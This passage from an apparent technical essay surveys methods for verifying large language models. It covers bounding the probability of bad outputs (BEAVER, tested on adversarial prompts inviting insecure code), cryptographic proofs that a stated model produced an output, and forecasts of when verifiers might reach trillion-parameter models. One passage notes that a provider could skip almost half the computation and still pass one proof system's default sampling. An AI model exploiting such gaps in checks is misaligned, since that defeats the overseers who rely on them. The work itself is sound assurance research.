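Many conditions are easy to check on a finished text but hard to enforce token by token. For these, a program can explore the tree of possible replies to one prompt and add up the probabilities of the replies that meet the condition. Each forward pass gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

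*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduces LLMCHECKER, a tool that explores part of this tree. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. It assigns the remaining probability to a dead end. A standard model checker, a program that analyses systems with a finite number of states, then computes the probability of reaching a text with a given property.

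In one test, the models continued the prompt "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The property checked was that the text leaned towards male terms.

| Model | States | Total time | Probability found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.2% |
| Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 55 minutes | 2.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 188,108 | 9.2 hours | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 13.3 hours | 3.7% |

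Genstruct and Mistral are the same size, but Mistral's tree had nine times as many states because Mistral spread its probability over more tokens. The variety of likely replies therefore affected the amount of computation more than the number of parameters did.

These probabilities are exact only for the truncated tree. Keeping 80 percent at each of five steps may retain only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of the total probability, and less if the limit of 15 tokens takes effect first. The longest test covered ten tokens with α = 0.6, so it may have retained as little as 0.6 percent of the total. A result of zero therefore doesn't show that the model never produces such text. In a two-token test on Gemma-2B, cutting k from 32,000 to 9 reduced the tree from 9,637 states to 499, and the probability found fell from 0.005 to 0.004.

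BEAVER solves this problem by counting the unexplored part as undecided. Suppose finished replies that pass a check have a total probability of 0.60, finished replies that fail have 0.15, and unfinished ones have 0.25. The probability of a passing reply then lies between 0.60 and 0.85. The method is branch and bound applied to texts instead of neurons. BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished reply, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves everything above a given probability in fewer forward passes.

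The largest model BEAVER was tested on was Llama-3.3-70B, running on two data-centre GPUs. The test used 300 adversarial prompts that invited insecure code, with replies of at most 32 tokens. For 155 prompts, BEAVER proved that at least one reply in ten would be insecure. For 25, it proved that at most one in ten would be, and it left the other 120 undecided. Across all five models tested, a prompt took about two minutes. On a similar test for toxic text, the 70-billion-parameter model needed an average of 511 forward passes per prompt and a 12-billion-parameter model needed 595, so the number of passes did not grow with model size.

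The number of forward passes BEAVER needs does grow with the length and variety of the replies. Suppose a model always has two equally likely next tokens. After ten tokens, each of the 1,024 possible beginnings has a probability just below 0.001, the threshold at which BEAVER stopped in this experiment. It would have used 1,023 forward passes without producing a result. Exploring every 32-token reply would take about 4 billion passes, and every 500-token reply about 10¹⁵⁰. Real models are often more predictable than this, but even moderate variety makes it impossible to enumerate long replies.

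With these settings, BEAVER also cannot prove that failures are very rare. To save memory, it drops unlikely tokens that together hold up to 1 percent of the probability at each step, and counts them as undecided. Over 32 tokens, this alone could leave 27 percent of the probability undecided. Proving that fewer than one reply in a million is harmful would require resolving almost all of that 27 percent.

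The tree is far deeper for models that reason at length before answering. Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this by sampling a chain of reasoning, holding it fixed and bounding only the answer that follows. For one reasoning model, 49 percent of the chains that contained a secure draft of the code led to an answer with at least a 10 percent chance of being insecure. The bound on each answer is exact, but the sampled chains give only statistical evidence about the chains that weren't sampled.

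Each BEAVER result applies to a single prompt and depends on the program that checks the replies. In the toxicity test, for example, a reply counts as toxic if a particular classifier gives it a score of at least 0.5.

### Proofs that a stated model produced an output

Someone who queries a model over the internet normally cannot tell which weights produced the reply, so a provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or less precise arithmetic. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic solution. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights, and then proves that each response came from the committed model.

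This is feasible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. A client can choose a list r of random numbers and compare Cr with A(Br). This takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, or about 1,365 times fewer for n = 4,096. If all arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Proofs of inference use a related test called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one random point. The client doesn't need the weights, because the commitment lets the provider prove the weights' contribution at that point.

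*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does arithmetic modulo a prime p of about 2 billion. Numbers that differ by a multiple of p count as equal, so a provider could cheat wherever a sum grew past p. *Sable* therefore also proves limits on the intermediate values.

Each proof covers one run on one input, so the prover doesn't have to bound a set of inputs, and no slack accumulates with depth. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of computation. The table gives results for four systems.

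| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 parts, at most 8 tokens | 1,259 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | A window of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). FlashProve is Anthropic's system, and its time is an average over batches of 24 windows on one GPU, calculated from the rate Solberg gives. Llama 4 Maverick uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes the proof much faster than you would expect from its total parameter count. By default, each FlashProve proof confirms only the token that follows the window, while a Sable proof covers a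 whole reply.

The overhead is still large. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run as to compute it, and Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times the time needed to process a prompt. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times in published systems. At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

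Floating-point results can change with the order of additions, so Sable and FlashProve replace the network with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the proof applies to that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. It scores 81.8 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2 percent for the original.

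Providers can save computation by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the provider commit to a record of the whole run and then prove a few parts of it, some chosen at random. Three random picks out of 163 parts have less than a 2 percent chance of including any particular part, so the method mainly catches cheating that affects much of the run.

Song's FlashProve-Next also samples, but it checks that the original floating-point computation stays within permitted rounding errors. If half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider who tried 2⁶⁴ times would almost certainly fail. But with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving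 work.

None of these proofs shows that an output is harmless or correct. A proof remains valid even if the committed model writes malware or gives a false diagnosis. Song also excludes from the proof's scope whether information from outside tools is true.

The proofs can still make other evidence more useful. If a laboratory has tested a set of weights, a proof of inference can show that the same weights produced a particular reply. With Sable or FlashProve, the laboratory would have to test the whole-number version.

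### Verified software around the model

A developer can also leave the model unverified and prove something about the software that carries out its requests. Suppose an assistant can request payments, and a permission check approves only payments of at most $100 to accounts on a list. The developer can prove that the check does this for every possible request. The proof then holds for a model of any size, including one that an attacker controls, and the effort it takes depends only on the length and complexity of the checking software.

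Such a proof guarantees exactly what the rule states. This rule would allow a thousand payments of $100, so a developer who wanted to limit total losses would have to add a running total. The proof also assumes that the model has no other way to make payments.

The same approach works for code that a model writes, if the model also supplies a proof for a trusted program to check. AI systems can already do substantial work of this kind. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Anthropic's model Claude formalized the main theorems behind VEIL in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. VEIL is a compiler that lets cryptographic proof systems hide secret data, and it rests on thirty pages of new arguments.

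FlashProve has a Lean proof that its protocol is sound, but according to Solberg, the C++ and GPU programs that implement it have only been tested, not proved correct. A bug in those programs could undermine the guarantee proved for the protocol.

Programs also affect systems that their proofs do not describe. A developer can prove that a program never writes outside one folder, but proving that its permitted network messages never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server would also require a formal description of that server.

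### Honesty and physical harm

The properties that matter most for advanced AI often concern the world outside the computer. A harmless action must not injure anyone, and whether it does depends on people and physical objects. An honest answer has to match what the model has learned, or at least not misrepresent it, and nobody has a formula for that.

This difficulty exists even for tiny networks. The head-on rule that Katz and colleagues proved for ACAS Xu covers only the network's advice. It does not guarantee that the two aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on the sensors, the aircraft and whoever controls the other one.

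In August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that this gap rules out strong proofs against the most serious AI threats in the near future. He criticized, among other proposals, one by Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson wrote that proofs apply to formal systems with complete rules, which biology lacks. To prove that a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to predict what it does to a human body. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life, while a body has about 36 trillion cells.

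Even a perfect model would need accurate starting data. Dickson noted that mapping one millionth of a human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

He also pointed out that some harms have no clear definition. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a proof that a chatbot never spreads misinformation would have to account for how people might use each reply.

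Omohundro accepted most of the individual points but not the conclusion. He replied that the known laws of physics already cover everyday conditions, and that engineers have formal models for their own fields. They also don't have to simulate every detail. A weight on a spring, for example, has the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from its resting point. Without friction or outside forces, E stays constant. Neither term can be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight moves. This is a proof about the entire future without any simulation.

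The example shows that a complicated future can have a simple limit, but it works because the spring has a short equation and a conserved quantity. Nobody has found anything comparable for the effects of a virus or a conversation. Omohundro's stronger argument is that people can design systems to be provable. He wants infrastructure that refuses an AI system's request unless the system proves the request follows set rules. His examples include software without security holes and hardware that does not leak cryptographic keys.

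The disagreement is smaller for such narrow goals. Programmers can specify and verify that a DNA synthesizer rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. That would not make the synthesizer safe against unknown pathogens, the harder claim Dickson criticized.

Omohundro also expected AI systems to match a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and they have since gone well beyond that level. Dickson had already granted that AI would help find proofs. His objection was about the models and specifications needed before anyone can start a proof.

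Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He argues that a proof that depends on a model of the world only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers examined specific threats directly.

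He also doubts that verified tools can replace general AI systems. Ordinary software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A user can also turn an advisory tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing it. Neither objection depends on how many parameters a model has.

One of Hatfield-Dodds's objections is that even models with a few billion parameters are far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. That fits the evidence on bound propagation, but it doesn't hold for all proofs about outputs or single runs, since BEAVER and FlashProve have handled much larger models.

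He adds that a proof is irrelevant if it treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. That claim is too strong. Rounding affects small networks too, but Murray's certifier accounts for it and still works on small 32-bit networks.

Dickson's points about physical laws, missing data and undefined harms would apply fully to a fifty-line program that controlled a DNA synthesizer. He also objected that a chatbot user could not know whether a safety proof matched the system they were connected to. That objection has weakened since 2024 because proofs of inference now offer a way to check this for the model's weights, but they cannot show that a physical machine matches its design.

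## Estimating the distance to frontier models

Most completed verification proofs are for networks far smaller than the language models people use every day. Measuring the gap requires knowing the size of those models, which some developers publish and others keep secret.

### The size of the target

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its size is public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a Chinese model announced in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a maximum input of 1 million tokens. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, builds on K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights in November. Before K3, the largest Chinese models were LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to Prothom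 Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 896 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks 16 of them for each token. The model therefore uses only some of its parameters for each token, 104 billion according to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier model in the series, Kimi K2 from 2025, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32.6 billion for each token.

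A verifier has to account for every expert that the router might pick for some input in the set, so it cannot count only the parameters active for a single input. If it can prove that the router makes the same choice throughout the set, it can ignore the other experts, just as a stable ReLU adds no slack. Otherwise, it may have to consider up to about 7 × 10³³ ways to pick 16 experts from 896, for a single token in a single layer. The model's output can also jump where the router's choice changes, and no Lipschitz bound holds across a jump.

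Less is known about closed models. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* notes that frontier laboratories do not release architectural details. It estimates about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, roughly a tenth the size of GPT-4. Those models are now old, and the estimates are weak evidence about the size of current ones.

A trillion parameters, or 10¹², is therefore a reasonable reference point. Several open models have passed it, and K3 has less than 3.2 times that many. If the largest closed models had ten trillion parameters, every distance below would grow by one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). The choice of starting point changes the distances by more than that.

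### Four starting points

| Network | Parameters | Result | Orders of magnitude to 10¹² | To Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 125 of 200 problems proved, whole image varies by 1/255 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 3.8 million | 100 of 200 proved and 29 refuted, whole image varies | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 17 of 18 proved and one refuted, from one pixel to the whole image | 3.9 | 4.3 |
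| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 22.4% of ImageNet images certified at a Euclidean radius of 1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The distance to a trillion parameters ranges from a factor of 500 to a factor of 13 million. The four rows are estimates of different quantities, so their average would be meaningless.

The results on vision transformers and ResNets show what α,β-CROWN can do when every pixel of an image may change. The VGG-16 figure is weaker evidence because Kaulen and colleagues do not report how many of the 17 proofs covered whole images, or at what radius. The distance of 3.9 orders of magnitude therefore applies to proving some property of a large network, and that property may be very narrow.

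LipNeXt is the closest to the target, but it is a classifier designed around its certificate, and it leaves out attention. A classifier of this kind would have to grow by 2.7 orders of magnitude to reach the target. That figure is not an estimate of the distance to certifying an existing language model, which has no useful Lipschitz bound at any size.

The distance also depends on what "verified" means. The compact proofs for finding the largest number covered every possible input, but the models had only about 8,300 weights, which is 8.1 orders of magnitude below a trillion. BEAVER bounded the probability of insecure code for single prompts on a 70-billion-parameter model, 1.2 orders below. FlashProve proved which model produced an output, for a model with 400.7 billion parameters, 0.4 orders below. The distance is zero for an output format enforced during generation. In general, proofs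 that cover more of a model's behaviour have been completed only for smaller networks.

### What a trillion parameters would require

Parameter counts leave out computing time, memory, tightness and the input set. We can estimate these using a hypothetical ReLU network with 100 layers of 100,000 neurons each. It has 10¹² weights and 10 million neurons, and reads 1,000 tokens from left to right. We assume the verifier can use 100,000 accelerators for 30 days, each with 80 GB of memory and the speed assumed in the earlier timing example. The network has no attention layers, so verifying a real transformer would take more resources.

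**Time.** Full CROWN takes about as long as running one forward pass for every neuron. For one token, that is less than five days on a single accelerator. For 1,000 tokens, it is 2 × 10¹¹ seconds on a single accelerator, or 23 days if the whole cluster shares the work perfectly, so one set of untuned bounds would just fit. At K3's full input length of a million tokens, the same cluster would need about 63,000 years.

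**Memory.** α-CROWN with a separate slope for every pair of neurons would need about 100 exabytes for 1,000 tokens. The cluster has 8 petabytes, about four orders of magnitude less. If all the neurons in a layer shared their slopes, 2 terabytes would be enough. Sharing loosens the bounds, but nobody has measured by how much at this width.

**Tightness.** No formula predicts how fast linear bounds loosen in a trained transformer. In the first transformer tests, going from one layer to three shrank the average certified radius by a factor of about 1.6 per added layer on film reviews and 2.6 on Yelp reviews. At that rate, the radius would shrink by another 20 to 40 orders of magnitude by 100 layers. Two added layers are very little evidence for this extrapolation, and training could change the rate completely. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the implied tightness factor per hidden layer was 0.1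 with adversarial training and 0.93 with IBP training, which compound to 10⁻⁹⁹ and about 0.0007 over 99 hidden layers. For comparison, the best gain from the new bounds on products in attention was a factor of 3.6, about half an order of magnitude.

The number of possible inputs rises from the earlier count of 10⁴⁵⁰⁵ for texts of 1,000 tokens to about 10⁴⁵⁰⁵¹⁵⁰ for texts of a million tokens. Context lengths are also growing quickly. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* lists an input limit of 256,000 tokens for K2.6, about a quarter of K3's. Nobody has written an output condition for the general behaviour of a language model, which is a greater difficulty than the number of texts.

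The table ranks these obstacles by how early they would stop an attempt to prove a general safety claim.

| Rank | Obstacle | Shortfall for the imaginary network | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input set and output condition | No number applies, because the condition does not exist | Prove a narrower property |
| 2 | Tightness | 20 to 40 orders of magnitude if the early trend continued | Train the network for tight bounds |
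| 3 | Memory | 4 orders with one slope per pair | Share slopes and accept looser bounds |
| 4 | Time for one set of bounds | None at 1,000 tokens, 6 orders at a million | Bound hidden neurons with a cheaper method |

The lack of an output condition comes first because a verifier needs one to start. Local robustness has an exact definition, so the first obstacle there is the tightness of the bounds. The number of cases in branch and bound has no separate row because it depends on how tight the first bound is.

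The workarounds for memory and time limits both loosen the bounds, which worsens the tightness problem. More hardware would therefore mainly ease the memory and time limits, which are already the least important obstacles.

The order changes again for a network like LipNeXt, where time, memory and tightness matter little and low accuracy is the main obstacle.

Rounding is another obstacle for any model in current use. Moonshot AI trained K3 to run with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, so a proof about K3 in exact arithmetic would not show that the deployed version behaves the same way. Murray's certifier accounts for rounding, but it certified nothing even in 16-bit arithmetic.

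### Fitting a date

It is tempting to draw a line through the largest networks solved so far and read off the year in which it reaches a trillion parameters. If the record grew from P₁ parameters in year t₁ to P₂ in year t₂, the doubling time is

D = (t₂ - t₁) / log₂(P₂/P₁),

and the line reaches 10¹² in the year

t₂ + D · log₂(10¹²/P₂).

For example, Reluplex verified ACAS Xu networks with 13,000 parameters in 2017, and α,β-CROWN solved the VGG-16 problems in 2025. The record parameter count therefore doubled 13.4 times in eight years, or once every seven months. Another 12.8 doublings at that rate would take until 2033.

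Other choices of endpoints are just as easy to defend:

| First endpoint | Second endpoint | Doubling time | Year at 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 2017 | VGG-16, 2022 | 4.5 months | 2027 |
| ACAS Xu, 2017 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 6 months | 2031 |
| ACAS Xu, 2017 | VGG-16, 2025 | 7 months | 2033 |
| ACAS Xu, 2017 | CIFAR-100 ResNets, 2025 | 12 months | 2043 |
| Three-layer text transformer, 2020 | Six-layer text transformer, 2026 | 2.3 years | 2065 |
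| ACAS Xu, 2017 | Vision transformers, 2025 | 3.1 years | 2099 |
| VGG-16, 2022 | VGG-16, 2026 | No growth | Never |

The projections range from 2027 to never. The first row assumes that verifiers solved VGG-16 problems as soon as the network entered the competition in 2022. That row's projection has already failed, because it implied that verifiers would solve a network of about 230 billion parameters in 2026, when the largest network in the competition still had 138 million.

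The two studies in the text transformer row are the most directly comparable, since both let one word's embedding vary. Their networks had 1.6 million and 9.4 million weights. But each team chose its own network, and neither tried to find the largest one it could handle, so the increase may reflect those choices more than progress in verification.

Frontier models are also growing. From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, the largest open model in the series grew 2.7-fold in about a year, which is a doubling every eight months. If that growth continued, the line from ACAS Xu to VGG-16 in 2025, which rises only slightly faster, would not catch up until about 2078, and the lines with doubling times of 12 months or more never would.

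But the measured growth rate of frontier models also depends on the endpoints. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* lists GShard, a model from 2020, with more than 600 billion parameters. From GShard to K3, model size doubled about every 2.7 years. At that slower rate, the same verification trend line would catch up in about 2035 instead of 2078. Another reason for caution is that frontier models started to shrink in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the trend after GPT-3 had continued, models with close to 10 trillion parameters would have followed GPT-4.

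### Assumptions that break

Even with perfect data, these lines would be poor forecasts, because they assume that four things stay the same.

**Architecture.** ACAS Xu networks contain only linear layers and ReLUs. K3 has routers, two kinds of attention, and connections that retrieve information from earlier layers. A verifier needs sound bounds and working software for each new component. Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to fix three incompatibilities before they could run branch and bound on a vision transformer with about 75,000 parameters on two GPUs. The model's weights took up 0.3 MB, but the search needed 1,020 MB on each GPU.

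**Specifications.** A line from ACAS Xu to the ResNets treats a specification with five varying inputs and one with 3,072 as the same task.

**The share of unstable neurons.** If one percent of the imaginary network's neurons were unstable, a single token would involve 100,000 unstable neurons and up to about 10³⁰¹⁰³ cases. To keep that maximum as low as in the 32-layer network from the earlier timing example, the share would have to fall to 0.013 percent. Training can reduce the share, but nobody has measured it in a network this large. This count does not apply to K3, because its activation function, the Sigmoid Tanh Unit, is smooth and stays curved after a split.

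A new method can raise the record suddenly. LipNeXt, for example, reached 2 billion parameters largely because it used a way to keep matrices orthogonal that takes less compute, and extrapolating from earlier results could not have predicted this. AI systems could cause more such jumps, since they already write verifiers and prove difficult theorems. That possibility makes a late date such as 2099 implausible, but it does not support any particular earlier date.

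### What researchers say about scale

Verification researchers' most optimistic claim about scale concerns purpose-built networks. Hu and colleagues report "non-saturating gains with increasing model size" and conclude that Lipschitz certification can benefit from the same scaling trends as the rest of machine learning. Their measurements support this for width up to a billion parameters, but not for depth, where the last doubling brought no gain. They also say that gains levelled off quickly in earlier work on larger certified networks.

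Vorobyov and Ilyushin are more cautious about spreading a verifier over many GPUs. They expect diminishing returns from dividing only the stored weights, so they propose dividing the tuned slopes as well, and moving from two GPUs to four and then eight. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators just to run K3. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the model's weights alone would fill 140 accelerators with 80 GB each, and the verifier would need additional memory for its coefficients.

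Others have doubted that verifiers can handle large networks at all. In 2020, Xu, Shi and colleagues concluded that full CROWN cannot scale to large networks, and Hatfield-Dodds considers even models with a few billion parameters far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. Tegmark, however, expects useful verification of language models to be possible, arguing that only their algorithms would need proofs.

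These views conflict less than they seem to, because Hu and colleagues discuss networks designed for certification, the doubters discuss existing networks, and Tegmark would replace the network with a program. The table of distances fits the first two views, since the purpose-built LipNeXt is much closer to a trillion parameters than the ResNets are. There is hardly any evidence yet for or against Tegmark's prediction at this scale. None of these claims includes a date, so they cannot confirm or refute the projections above.

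Better data would improve the estimate more than better curve fitting. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that future competitions include benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year. Such a benchmark could keep the same specification and training method and offer the same network in many sizes. The largest size solved each year would then reflect progress in verifiers rather than changes in what people submit.

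### What ten times more hardware buys

The effect of better hardware is easier to predict. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about two and a half years. This figure is the total for all chips sold, not the speed of a single chip, so a verifier would have to spread its work over more chips to benefit fully.

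The table shows how much further each calculation could go with ten times the computing power or, for the slopes, ten times the memory.

| Calculation | Growth in cost | What a tenfold gain allows |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, Lipschitz certificates or smoothing with a fixed number of samples | In proportion to parameters | 10 times the parameters |
| Full CROWN on a wider network | Parameters to the power 1.5 | 4.6 times the parameters |
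| Full CROWN on a deeper network | Square of parameters | 3.2 times the parameters |
| Full CROWN on a longer text | Square of tokens | 3.2 times the tokens |
| One slope per pair, wider network | In proportion to parameters | 10 times the parameters |
| One slope per pair, deeper network | Square of parameters | 3.2 times the parameters |
| Branch and bound, worst case | Doubles with each unstable neuron | 3 more unstable neurons |
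| Checking every text of a given length | 32,000-fold with each token | About a fifth of a token |

Suppose the bounds stayed tight enough and only computing power mattered. A method whose compute is proportional to network size would then need about 10 years of hardware growth to get from VGG-16 to a trillion parameters. Full CROWN would need about 15 years if the network grew in width and 19 if it grew in depth.

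Frontier models would keep growing in the meantime. K3 is 2.7 times as large as K2, which is slightly more than computing power grows in a year. If both trends continued, methods whose computation is proportional to model size would roughly keep pace with frontier models, and full CROWN would fall further behind every year.

Better hardware makes almost no difference when the required computation grows exponentially. Two and a half years of growth in computing power would let a verifier handle three more unstable neurons in the worst case, out of 100,000 in the imaginary network. Extending an exhaustive check of texts by one token would take 11 years of such growth.
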